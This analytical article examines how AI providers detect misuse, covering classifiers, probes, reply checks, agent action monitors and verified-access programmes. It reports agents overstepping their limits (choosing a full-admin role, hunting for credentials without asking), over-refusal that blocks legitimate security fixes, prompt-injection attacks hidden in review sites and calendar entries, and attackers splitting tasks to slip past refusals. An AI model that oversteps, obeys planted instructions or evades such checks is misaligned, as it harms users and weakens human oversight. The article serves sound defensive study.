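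The training data pose a further problem, because each exchange has one label for the whole text. A harmful reply may open with several innocent sentences, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for scoring those as harmless. Cunningham and colleagues use a weighted penalty instead:

*L* = Σ<sub>t</sub> *w*<sub>t</sub> × *ℓ*(*y*, σ(*z̄*<sub>t</sub>))

*w*<sub>t</sub> = exp(*z̄*<sub>t</sub>/*τ*) / Σ<sub>u</sub> exp(*z̄*<sub>u</sub>/*τ*)

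*L* is the total penalty for one exchange, and both sums run from token *M* to the last token. The label *y* is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. *ℓ* is −log(*p*) if the exchange is harmful and −log(1 − *p*) if it is harmless, where *p* is the predicted probability of harm. The weight *w*<sub>t</sub> is larger where the smoothed score is higher. In these formulas, *τ* controls how strongly the weights favour high scores and is not a threshold. Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1.

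If a harmless reply has smoothed scores of −3, −3 and 2, the third position receives almost 99% of the weight, and the total penalty is about 2.1, compared with about 0.74 for a plain average of the three penalties. The weighting therefore trains the probe to avoid confident mistakes on harmless text, but adds almost no penalty for low scores early in a harmful reply.

Combining smoothing and weighting let fewer attacks through than using either alone. Every version in that test had a threshold that refused 0.1% of WildChat, so the gain was in attacks caught. A developer could instead raise the combined version's threshold to refuse fewer people.

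Smoothing can also fail badly on long texts. Kramár and colleagues tested a simpler linear probe that scored each request by the highest value its running average reached. It flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security and nearly 14% of very long harmless coding requests, because any one passage in a long document can trigger a flag. Averaging over the entire text instead reduced these rates to 8% and 0.5%, but missed 99% of attacks hidden in long requests.

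### What Anthropic's refusal rates measure

The next table shows results for the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues compared. The cost column covers only the classifiers, with the first system as 100%, and the table includes only weaknesses serious enough to meet the definition above.

| System | Protected model | Classifier cost | Weaknesses per 1,000 attack attempts | Production refusals |
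|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150% | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8% | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The system that read the request and reply together had a refusal rate of 0.038%, compared with 0.073% for the system that didn't. This difference may not reflect fewer false positives, because both figures are flag rates on unlabelled traffic and nobody established which of the refused users were harmless. The two systems also protected different models, whose users may have asked for different things.

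The thresholds are another reason for caution, because Cunningham and colleagues set both systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, which largely fixed how often they would interrupt ordinary conversation. Any benefit from reading the reply should then appear mainly as better detection, as it did in the red-teaming. Other factors can also change the refusal rate considerably. It rose from 0.036% to 0.050% between the systems in the last two rows, although both read whole exchanges.

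The measurement period is also not entirely clear. According to one caption in the paper, the rates come from the first week after each system's deployment, but according to the main text, the final system's 0.05% comes from a month of shadow deployment.

Sharma and colleagues' earlier figure of 0.38% is even harder to compare. It is the increase in refusals over an unprotected model in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 more refusals, and the classifiers used covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic describes the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. If the figures are comparable at all, about nine tenths of that fall had already happened by the first row of the table, before the company introduced an exchange classifier.

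Training and thresholds have a very large effect. Sharma and colleagues' prototype had separate classifiers for requests and replies and refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. An improved version with the same set of rules refused about 1.74%. When setting thresholds for their later system, they fixed limits on false positives, then looked for the settings that caught the most attacks within them. A provider that does this decides in advance how many harmless users to interrupt, and a better classifier lets it catch more misuse for the same number of interruptions.

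### The same classifiers with and without the reply

A more direct test is to run one classifier on the same cases twice, once with the reply and once without. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues did this with five open classifiers in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026). They sent 6,000 requests to seven open models and had another language model label nearly 42,000 replies. A reply counted as harmful if it complied with a malicious intent.

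They trained the classifiers on requests paired with their replies, then tested them on 6,998 new pairs, of which about 249 were harmful. For the request-only test, they withheld the reply and chose a new threshold. The false-positive rates below are calculated from the precision and recall they report.

| Classifier | False-positive rate, request only | False-positive rate, with reply | Recall, request only | Recall, with reply |
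|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 2.6% | 1.5% | 61.0% | 75.5% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 2.9% | 1.7% | 66.7% | 75.1% |
| WildGuard | 2.3% | 2.1% | 59.0% | 75.9% |
| LAYA | 2.5% | 1.7% | 61.4% | 71.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 41% | 1.1% | 85.1% | 87.6% |

Every classifier improved on both measures. For the first four, false positives fell by between 9% and 41%, and the odds that a flag was correct rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.1. Llama Guard improved far more, largely because it was close to useless without a reply. The request-only results may understate how well classifiers can do without the reply, because Mishra and colleagues did not train any classifier on requests alone.

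The definition of "harmless" matters more here than the choice of classifier. The study sent each of 1,000 test requests, 578 of them labelled malicious, to seven models. Only about 249 of the 7,000 replies were harmful, so at least 56% of the "harmless" request-reply pairs came from requests labelled malicious. Many of these requests were attempts to override a model's instructions rather than direct requests for harmful information. A request-only classifier cannot detect whether the model will refuse or ignore such an attempt. If it flags one that fails, the study counts a false positive, but a provider that prohibits attempts might consider the flag correct.

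Before the extra training, WildGuard flagged about 3,270 of the harmless pairs (48%) with only the request, and about 180 (2.7%) with the reply. If WildGuard were used as its own effect check, it could therefore confirm at most 180 of the 3,270 false flags, so *g*, the share of false flags confirmed, would be at most about 0.06. The share of true flags confirmed, *s*, would be between 0.68 and 0.88. The check would multiply the odds that an alert is correct by at least 12.

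The published results look similar to those of the better of the two hypothetical checks described earlier, but they don't separate errors by the label on the request. We therefore can't tell how many of the cleared flags involved innocent people and how many involved attackers whom the model had refused. A provider could rely on this result if it only wants to know whether its model gave dangerous help, but if it wants to stop banning innocent users, it needs the errors on harmless requests alone.

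The labels add some uncertainty. Two people checked 1,050 of the pairs, and one marked 161 as harmful while the other marked only 103. A classifier that agreed perfectly with the first person would look prone to false alarms by the second person's labels. The seven models are also small by current standards (2 billion to 27 billion parameters), and every request was a single message. A frontier model may refuse a different set of requests, and some of its harmful replies may be harder to recognise.

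### Harmless requests that look harmful

Other researchers test classifiers on harmless requests written or chosen to look dangerous. All the classifiers in the next table read only the request. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) presents Arbiter and tests it on XSTest, which includes questions such as how to kill a computer process. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) presents LR-Guard and tests it on WildJailbreak, whose harmless requests have the form of jailbreaks. Kramár and colleagues use harmless security requests that their experts chose for their resemblance to attacks.

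| Classifier | Harmless requests | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Arbiter | XSTest | 4.8% |
| LR-Guard | WildJailbreak | 9.05% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Security | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Security | 14.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Security | 25.5% |
| Kramár and colleagues' selected probe | Security | 6.7% |

On ordinary short requests, the last four classifiers had false-positive rates of 0.2% to 0.7%. Their rates on the security requests were 10 to 47 times as high. This was partly a choice. When Kramár and colleagues set the probes' thresholds, they weighted a false flag on ordinary traffic 25 times as heavily as one on a harmless security request, and they considered occasional mistakes on the security requests acceptable. A provider with many security customers might choose a different weighting, or add a check of the model's reply for those customers.

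LR-Guard's precision in the same test was 99%, even though it wrongly flagged 19 of the 210 harmless requests (9%). Precision was this high because WildJailbreak's test set also has 2,000 harmful requests. If one request in 10,000 were misuse and the harmless requests were as hard to classify as those in the test set, only about one flag in 940 would be correct.

These rates can't be compared with published results for classifiers that read replies because the tests differ too much. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) tests seven existing guard models and three sizes of the team's own new model on classifying requests and replies, using F1, which combines precision and recall. The largest new model averages 90.0 on English requests and 83.9 on English replies, while WildGuard averages 85.8 and 79.9. Every model averages lower on replies than on requests, even though a reply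 normally comes with its request and so offers more evidence.

This is probably because judging replies is harder. A request counts as unsafe if it seeks something harmful, while a reply counts as unsafe only if it provides it. The datasets also differ. BeaverTails, for example, labels questions and answers as pairs, and F1 scores on it range from 62.4 for one version of ShieldGemma to 86.6 for two versions of Qwen3Guard. None of these averages measures the false-positive rate for harmless users, so they can't show whether adding the reply would keep those users from being flagged.

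The Qwen Team found that datasets disagree more about which requests are unsafe than about which replies are. Some label a borderline request safe because the model is expected to answer it safely, an approach the team calls "trust-but-verify", while others label it unsafe so that it is stopped at the start. An effect check follows the first approach, so a provider would have to label its test data the same way. Otherwise, it would count the check's correct dismissals as missed misuse.

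A classifier that reads the reply can still react to alarming words in harmless text, such as "kill" in an answer about killing a computer process. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a guard that can flag a reply based on either an overall safety score or a second component that detects harmful categories. Adding the second component raised F1 on a set of adversarial replies from 88.9 to 91.0. On replies to XSTest's questions, it lowered F1 from 75.0 to 74.3 because the category detector sometimes reacted to superficial cues in harmless text.

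The simplest way to check a reply is to look only at whether the model refused. One version of Qwen3Guard recognised 98.4% of refusals on a standard test, but about one in six of the replies it labelled as refusals were not refusals. A provider that dismissed every flag followed by an apparent refusal could therefore miss some replies that helped an attacker.

A model's refusals may also overlap with what a probe detects. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports that monitors on internal activations had no advantage over the model's own refusals when set to flag as many harmless requests as the model refused. A provider that flags requests with a probe and then looks for refusals could therefore be using much the same signal twice.

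### Checking the reply before the user reads it

A provider that wants to use the reply must decide when the user may read it. *SentGuard* (2026) gives formulas for the total time under three arrangements. Let *n* be the number of tokens in the reply, *v* the number the model writes per second, *k* the number of sentences and *d* the time for one check:

- Check once after the whole reply: *n*/*v* + *d*
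- Pause after every sentence to check it: *n*/*v* + *k* × *d*
- Check each sentence while the model writes the next: *n*/*v* + (*k* − 1) × Δ + *d*

Here Δ is how much longer a check takes than writing an average sentence, or zero if the check is faster. *SentGuard* uses a reply of 160 tokens in 16 sentences and a check that takes 0.036 seconds. At an assumed 50 tokens per second, the totals are about 3.24, 3.78 and 3.24 seconds. The first and third are equal, but if the provider holds back the whole reply, the user sees nothing for more than three seconds. If it releases each sentence once the check has cleared it, the first one appears after about a quarter of a second.

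A slower check changes which arrangement to choose. If a large language model needed two seconds for each judgement, the third arrangement would take about 32 seconds, while checking once at the end would take about 5. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) makes a similar calculation for single tokens. If the guard checks a token faster than the model writes one, it can block an unsafe token before it reaches the user. Otherwise the system must hold text back, and the user receives it only as fast as the guard can check it.

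Much of the evidence appears early in the reply. In Mishra and colleagues' tests, classifiers given only the first 30% of the reply reached about 85% to 95% of their full performance on a measure that combines precision and recall across all thresholds. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that its guard interrupted 95% of harmful answers when checking them sentence by sentence. That test used a threshold chosen for early interruption, and a provider that wanted few false positives would have to accept lower recall.

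Reading in stages can also cause false positives. Llama Guard's threshold suited complete replies, but at that threshold it flagged almost every pair when the reply was missing, so a system that used the same threshold from the start would have stopped nearly every conversation. Mishra and colleagues measured their classifiers at fixed points and did not run the complete monitor, so the number of harmless replies it would interrupt is unknown.

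An early verdict is also better for stopping a reply than for clearing one. The provider can act as soon as instructions for making a poison appear, but a harmless opening doesn't rule out harmful text later. An attacker who knows when the check happens can ask for a harmless introduction. The provider can release text gradually to a flagged user, but it should not dismiss the flag until the reply is complete. Stopping a reply also depends on the software working as intended. During Sharma and colleagues' red-teaming, a fault let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply.

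Checking only flagged requests adds a modest amount of computation. The classifier in the earlier invented example flagged 5,095 exchanges in a million. If the provider had been blocking all of these before a reply, letting the model answer them in full would add about 0.5% to the number of replies it generates. The checking model would run once per flagged reply, so it could be fairly large without adding much computation overall. Checking every exchange can add much more. Sharma and colleagues' separate classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model, although Anthropic puts the figure for the later probe-based system at about 1%.

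Another way to avoid delay is to let a weaker model answer at once, as Anthropic does with Fable 5. But the weaker model's reply is poor evidence of what the stronger one would have written. In Mishra and colleagues' study of seven models, 509 requests got a harmful reply from at least one model, but only 18 got one from all seven. To avoid delay and still check the stronger model's reply, the provider could show the weaker model's answer while the stronger model writes a hidden one, then offer the stronger model's answer if the check clears it. The provider would have to pay for two replies to each flagged request.

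None of these arrangements can help when a classifier blocks a request immediately, because there is no reply to check. Mishra and colleagues suggest keeping immediate blocks for the most severe categories. A provider that did so for biological weapons would avoid generating the most dangerous text, but it couldn't use a reply check to correct the error when the classifier wrongly blocked a vaccine researcher's question.

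## Do an agent's actions show whether a request was misuse?

When a model works as an agent, an action monitor can check its tool calls as well as its text. Learned monitors generally work from the tool name, arguments and result of each call, according to *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026). The arguments identify the target, such as a folder, a server or an email address. A monitor with access to the computer can also check which account the agent is using, what that account may do and which files changed.

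The details of an agent's actions can matter more than the wording of the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that was asked to set up read-only access to billing records but chose a role with full administrative control. The request was harmless, and the problem was the role named in the tool call.

A classifier trained on text may be bad at judging actions. Fokou (2026), in *PARALLAX*, tested a security layer for agents on 50 legitimate actions, such as installing software, writing files and sending email. The system blocked 18 of them when a text classifier screened every type of action, and none when seven error-prone types went to a language model instead. The classifier caused 14 of the 18 errors because it was trained on malicious prompts and misclassified ordinary file contents as attacks. The language model caused the other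 four. It judged those commands in both setups and happened to allow them in the second, so the rerouting explains only 14 of the 18 corrections. With only 50 actions tested, the true false positive rate could still be several percent.

### Two flagged requests

Suppose two users each give an agent access to the office network and ask it to repair the office backup script. A classifier flags both requests because the script encrypts files on other computers.

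For the first user, the agent reads the error log and finds that the backup account's password has expired. It tells the user, who renews the password. The agent then runs the script on a folder of three test files. The script encrypts copies of the files, leaves the originals unchanged and uploads the copies to a server that has been in the script's settings for a year. The agent then downloads one copy, decrypts it and compares it with the original. A thief could have told the same story, but these actions leave the office with intact files and a working way to restore them, so an effect check can dismiss the flag.

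The second user's agent starts by reading the same files. The user then tells it to change the upload address to a server the office has never used, encrypt the originals instead of copies, and delete the older backups. Together, these changes would leave the owner unable to recover the files without the user's help. A company might need a new address because it is changing servers, but a backup doesn't require deleting every other copy. The check can confirm the flag once the agent has edited the script, before it encrypts or deletes anything.

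An agent can take steps its user didn't request, which makes its actions less reliable evidence of the user's intent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit an access error and began searching settings files for other credentials without asking. If the first user's agent had done this, its log would have looked much like a thief's. An effect check therefore needs the user's messages as well as the tool calls, to separate what the user requested from what the agent did on its own.

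### Do the actions fit the task?

Many action monitors compare the agent's steps with the user's task. Several of them, including Agent-Sentry, were designed to stop prompt injection, an attack in which the user is the victim of instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis et al., 2025) describes AlignmentCheck, a monitor of this kind from Meta. A large language model receives the user's goal and the agent's steps so far, including its written reasoning, and judges whether the agent is still pursuing the goal. In one example, a travel-planning agent reads a review site that contains a hidden instruction to send the user's chat history to another server. AlignmentCheck is meant to stop the agent when it starts summarising the chat history, because planning a trip doesn't require that.

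Meta's researchers tested AlignmentCheck on 600 scenarios in simulated smartphone apps, half of them with hidden instructions. It caught over 80% of the hijacked runs and wrongly flagged under 4% of the harmless ones. They also applied it to recorded runs of ten models on AgentDojo, a public set of 97 agent tasks with matching attacks. The attack success rate fell from 17.6% to 2.9%, so AlignmentCheck caught about 84% of the attacks that had worked. The share of harmless runs that finished the task without a flag fell from 47.7% to 43.1%, which implies that it wrongly flagged about one in ten successful harmless runs, more than twice the rate on Meta's own scenarios.

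In Claude Code's "auto mode", a monitor decides whether the agent may run commands that would otherwise need the user's approval. It receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the monitor into approving a bad action, and removes tool results because they may contain hidden instructions.

The monitor first gives a quick yes-or-no answer and errs towards blocking. If that answer is to block, the same model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step. On 10,000 tool calls from Anthropic's employees, adding the second step reduced the false-positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, it raised the share of misses from 6.6% to 17%.

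The slower check confirms about 89% of true flags (*s*) and 5% of false ones (*g*), almost the same as the better of the invented checks. It multiplies the odds that a flag is correct by about 19 without any new evidence, probably because the quick check uses the material so crudely. A second check can therefore help by analyzing the same evidence more carefully, at least when the first one is deliberately overcautious.

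Anthropic also varied what the monitor received. The monitor did worse on cases of overstepping when its input included the agent's explanations and tool results. With tool calls alone, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked some that users had plainly requested. The user's messages thus helped prevent false positives but also contributed to misses. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it.

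BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a harsher test in which auto mode did much worse. It missed 81% of 142 unauthorised actions and blocked about 20% of 111 acceptable ones. Some of the unauthorised actions bypassed the classifier because Claude Code lets certain file edits through automatically, but the miss rate was 70% even among actions that should have reached it. This is a second-hand account, and another Claude model did most of the labelling, with human verification. Still, the gap between this 81% miss rate and the 17% in Anthropic's 52 cases is a reason not to rely on Anthropic's figure.

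### Running the task again

If a hidden instruction is controlling an agent, the agent should do much the same thing without the user's request. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, turned this idea into a test. Suppose a user asks for a summary of today's appointments, and a calendar entry contains a hidden instruction to email the user's bank details to a stranger. MELON works in four steps:

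1. The agent reads the calendar and proposes its next tool call.
2. A second run of the same model receives the calendar data, but a neutral instruction replaces the user's request. It tells the model to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it.
3. MELON stores the tool calls from the neutral run and compares the agent's proposed call with all of them. For an email, it compares the recipients and ignores the text.
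4. If the similarity between two calls exceeds 0.8, where 1 means practically the same meaning, MELON stops the agent before it acts.

Here both runs try to email the stranger, so MELON detects an attack. Without the hidden instruction, the neutral run would normally just summarise the calendar.

Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on AgentDojo with three models. With GPT-4o, the strongest attack succeeded in 51% of cases without a defence and about 1% with MELON. MELON flagged 9 of the 97 harmless tasks. In all nine, the user had told the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. They consider these flags justified because such requests are risky. But the users had done nothing wrong, so an alert that treated them as suspects would be a false positive.

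The same tests provide some evidence that a monitor can avoid false positives without examining actions. A small text classifier flagged 60 of the 97 harmless tasks, but GPT-4o, prompted to look for malicious instructions in the retrieved text, flagged none. However, the GPT-4o detector reacted to hidden instructions even when the agent would have ignored them. Under the strongest attack, the agent completed 54% of users' tasks without a defence, 33% with MELON and only 11% with the GPT-4o detector.

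MELON roughly doubles the number of model calls, and it examines only tool calls. Of 66 attacks it failed to detect, 73% used the text of the reply, for instance to persuade the user to make an expensive purchase.

Zhu and colleagues propose reducing errors by running the test with many different neutral instructions and averaging the results. Let *n* be the number of neutral runs, *μ* the average similarity score for harmless actions and *θ* the threshold for an alert. The chance of a false alert is then at most:

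exp(−2*n*(*θ* − *μ*)²)

With 100 runs, an average of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.5, the formula gives about 0.03%. It assumes that the runs make independent mistakes, which is doubtful here because all nine false positives came from the same kind of request, and another neutral instruction could easily produce the same matches. When the researchers tried four alternatives, the share of harmless tasks completed stayed between 67% and 70%, compared with 68% for the original.

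### Judging an action before it runs

An effect check has to happen before an agent deletes a database or emails a customer list, so it must rely on the action's likely effect. Reversible actions can run before the check, as long as the system keeps what it needs to undo them.

Claude Code lets an agent read and search files without approval. It also allows edits inside the user's project, because the user can review them in the project's record of changes. Most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, first go to a monitor, which is instructed to judge what a command would do in practice, however harmless it looks. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the monitor evaluates the script's contents.

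Claude Code also looks up facts that determine a command's effect. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the monitor receives the current state of the project. Before the agent sends code to a repository (a shared store for code), the monitor receives the repository's status as public, private or trusted, because a command that is routine with one repository can leak a company's code with another.

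This extra context seems to help. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI safety, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the monitor, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings. The new version was tested on a set of attacks that Anthropic never received. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic doesn't report what happened to false positives.

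Running the office script on an isolated copy of the system would also show whether it encrypts copies of files or the originals, but not what the recipient of an uploaded document would do with it.

Asking a person to approve each command is a weak alternative. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, and the comparison doesn't include false positives. The study still suggests that people should review only the few irreversible actions that a monitor can't classify.

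The next table lists the tests that measured both kinds of error. For AgentDojo, recall is the share of otherwise successful attacks that the method stopped.

| Method | Test | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignmentCheck | Meta's 600 scenarios | Under 4% | Over 80% |
| AlignmentCheck | Recorded AgentDojo runs | About 10% | About 84% |
| MELON | AgentDojo, GPT-4o, strongest attack | 9.3% | About 98% |
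| Auto mode, quick check only | Employees' tool calls; 52 cases of overstepping | 8.5% | 93.4% |
| Auto mode, both checks | The same | 0.4% | 83% |
| Auto mode, outside test | 253 actions | 19.8% | 19% |

### When the user is the suspect

None of these figures measures how well a monitor detects malicious users. Like Agent-Sentry, the methods judge an agent's actions by what the user wants, and Zhu and colleagues explicitly assume that every user's task is legitimate. AlignmentCheck would therefore have no basis for flagging an agent that copied the office's documents on a thief's orders. MELON would probably clear the thief too, because the copying depends entirely on his request. The neutral run wouldn't repeat it, and MELON treats that difference as a sign that nothing is wrong.

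MELON could also help providers avoid wrongful bans. Suppose a provider is about to ban an account because its agent tried to steal passwords. If the agent makes the same attempt when rerun on the same documents with a neutral prompt, the instruction probably came from a document, and the user may be a victim. However, an attacker who knew about the test could plant the instruction in their own file as an excuse.

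AlignmentCheck could compare an agent's actions with the user's story. The second user in the example above claimed to want a backup but then ordered the agent to delete the existing ones. However, a thief who says he is moving the company's files to a new server can give orders that match his story.

The provider could also ignore the user's story and look for suspicious targets, but this works only if harmless users rarely have the same targets. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) examines a rule that flags any email to an address outside the company. The rule separated attacks from harmless messages when all the harmless messages were internal. In a company that also writes to customers, it would flag every email to them.

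### The same actions with and without permission

In a penetration test, a company pays security experts to break into its systems and report how they did it. Like attackers, the experts scan the network, find a weakness, exploit it and see how far they can get. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* describes a monitor called ChainWatch, which compares an agent's tool calls with six stages of a cyberattack. A competent penetration test would deliberately go through many of those stages.

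The problem also affects simpler requests. When OpenAI launched its access programme for security work in February 2026, it gave the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The user might want to fix the vulnerabilities or exploit them, and the search looks the same in both cases until the fixing or exploiting begins.

Better monitoring can't solve this if attackers and authorised testers take the same actions. A check then confirms both equally often, so *s*/*g* in the earlier formula is 1 and the odds of misuse don't change. Suppose 1 of 100 flagged users is an attacker and the other 99 are testers. After the provider has examined every command and changed file, the odds are still 1 to 99. It can alert on all 100 users or none of them, but it can't pick out the attacker.

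The provider needs facts about authorisation instead, such as who owns the target, whether the owner agreed to the test, and which systems and dates the agreement covers. OpenAI's rules on cyber abuse prohibit dual-use activity without proper authorisation, or beyond what the authorisation allows, so two people can run identical commands and only one of them breaks the rules.

Once the provider has these facts, the agent's actions again help show whether a request was misuse. If a tester has permission to test three servers, a monitor can compare the target of each tool call with that list and raise an alert when the agent tries a fourth. It can also look for actions that no test should include, such as demanding a ransom.

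### Access for verified users

Anthropic and OpenAI both relax some safeguards for security professionals who prove who they are. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three levels of access, while OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, now part of a product family called Daybreak, has two.

| Access level | Work it is meant for | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations |
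| Anthropic, Red Team | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits | Organisations |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Malware analysis, incident response, code review | Individuals and organisations |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Advanced authorised security assessments | Organisations |

Anthropic checks an individual's identity document and may ask for a live selfie. Organisations must provide registration details and commit to security measures, such as replacing access keys at least every seven days. For Red Team Access, a company's own testing team must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and supply evidence of its competence, such as professional certificates or a redacted test report. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications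 for Specialized Access. Everyone in the programme must normally let Anthropic retain data to look for misuse.

OpenAI's process for individuals also includes a government ID check, and since September 2026 members have needed a physical security key or similar hardware to keep their access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Users must switch on the relaxed safeguards for each request or project. The safeguards also depend on the level of access. With GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, Daybreak Blue members still get the standard safeguards, and only Daybreak Red reduces refusals. When OpenAI introduced trusted access for GPT-5.5, it still blocked activity such as credential theft, even for verified users.

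In the odds formula, verification mainly changes the base rate. Suppose 1 in 1,000 security requests from the general public is misuse, but only 1 in 100,000 from verified users (both numbers are invented). The same flag is then about 100 times less likely to be correct for a verified user, which justifies a higher threshold for that group.

But proof of identity doesn't establish that the next target belongs to the user or to a consenting client. In its published requirements for Red Team Access, Anthropic asks for confirmation that tests are authorised, but not for a list of the systems to be tested. A dishonest employee at an approved firm could attack another company with commands that look like the firm's normal work. Anthropic already requires customers to run a command proving that they administer a cloud account before they link it to the programme. A similar procedure could prove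 that a tester controls a target, though it wouldn't suit a consultant who has the owner's permission but no administrative access.

### What users object to

Verification can work quickly. A researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) describes being blocked by Claude in the morning and getting approval that afternoon. The work had not changed, so the later decision depended on who the researcher was.

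Others find the process intrusive. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes how Claude Code found a security flaw in his own product and a safeguard then stopped it from finishing the fix. He objects to handing over an identity document, waiting several working days, losing any exemption from data retention and possibly being rejected anyway. He instead used GLM 5.3, a model with public weights, which confirmed the flaw and helped fix it.

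Some of these complaints are stronger than others. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days, and organisations that already have a data-retention exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can keep it for internal work. But Anthropic says developers don't need the programme to review code or patch known flaws, which is close to what this engineer was doing. If his account is accurate, the safeguard produced an ordinary false positive, and joining a programme for security professionals was a burdensome way to correct it. OpenAI seems to have anticipated this problem, since it said in early 2026 that it wanted very few users to need trusted access.

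The engineer also argues that criminals can use models without safeguards. This is a good reason not to restrict help that those models provide equally well. It is less persuasive for attacks that only the most capable models can carry out, which are also the ones where a provider has most reason to ask for proof of authorisation.

Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares Anthropic's programme to banks' customer checks and questions whether its purpose is safety or protection from legal claims. Identity checks can also give inconsistent results. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher reports that Anthropic approved them at once but OpenAI rejected them despite their passing its identity check. Support staff told the researcher there was no way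 to escalate the case. Another user, in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), reports losing approved access overnight.

Both companies warn that approved users may still be blocked from doing permitted work. A freelance penetration tester can't apply to either company for the higher access levels as an individual, even with a signed contract from the target's owner, which is exactly the evidence that distinguishes a test from an attack. To get Red Team Access, a small firm without an industry accreditation or similar proof needs at least two certified testers and a business registration at least a year old.

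## What real misuse would the check miss?

An effect check can wrongly dismiss misuse that the classifier has caught. This is most likely when the harmful effect never happens, leaves no readable trace, is spread over many requests, or comes too late for the check to detect.

### Attempts that fail

As in the office example, a check for changed files would clear a thief if a firewall stopped the upload. It would also clear anyone whose request the provider blocked.

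Anthropic had such a case in May 2026. Someone asked Claude for help with a grant application for research on the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain. The project would study changes that help the virus spread and escape the immune system, which is dual-use work. The evidence indicated that the biology classifier had blocked every exchange. Anthropic investigated anyway, partly because the work was to take place at a military research institute. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service.

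A check that required a visible effect would have dropped this flag. A provider can avoid that by deciding separately whether to block a request and whether to keep a record of it. The block deals with the immediate danger, and the record lets someone investigate further. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page likewise lists investigation as a separate step between detecting an activity and banning the accounts involved.

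Most of these records would concern innocent people. In the earlier invented example, the better check dismisses about 4,750 harmless exchanges and 9.5 cases of misuse per million exchanges, so only about one record in 500 would concern misuse. A single record should therefore count for very little against a user, and the provider should delete it after a fixed time. The record would mainly be useful as context if the same user triggers another flag.

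In another case from Anthropic's September report, an Iranian group used Claude to build spying tools aimed at people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the group split the work into smaller tasks. A provider that had deleted the refused requests would have lost some of the clearest evidence of what the smaller tasks were for.

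### Closing accounts without proof of intent

The chikungunya project is one of five biology cases in the same report, all of which ended with bans. The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic writes that it does "not assert that they intended harm." Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, which draws on a New York Times article, explains that sensitive research and attempts to conceal it were together enough for Anthropic to close the accounts. For the last two cases, Anthropic gives the narrower reason that the users had evaded its restrictions on where people may use Claude.

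Checking what the requests led to would not have shown what these scientists intended. One of them used Claude to build a catalogue of venom molecules and a program for improving them. The stated goal was to develop painkillers and other medicines, but the catalogue also covered molecules that act on targets involved in paralysis. It would look the same whether its owner wanted a medicine or a poison. The biology classifier let most of this work through because Anthropic designed it to stop novices from obtaining known biological weapons.

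Concealment is ambiguous too. Scientists in countries without access to Claude have to hide their location to use it, even for harmless research, so a hidden location doesn't distinguish a weapons programme there from other work. Hiding the subject of the research is somewhat better evidence of misuse. In the fifth case, a researcher told Claude to keep the identity of a bacterial toxin vague in progress reports. But scientists have ordinary reasons to be vague, such as protecting unpublished results.

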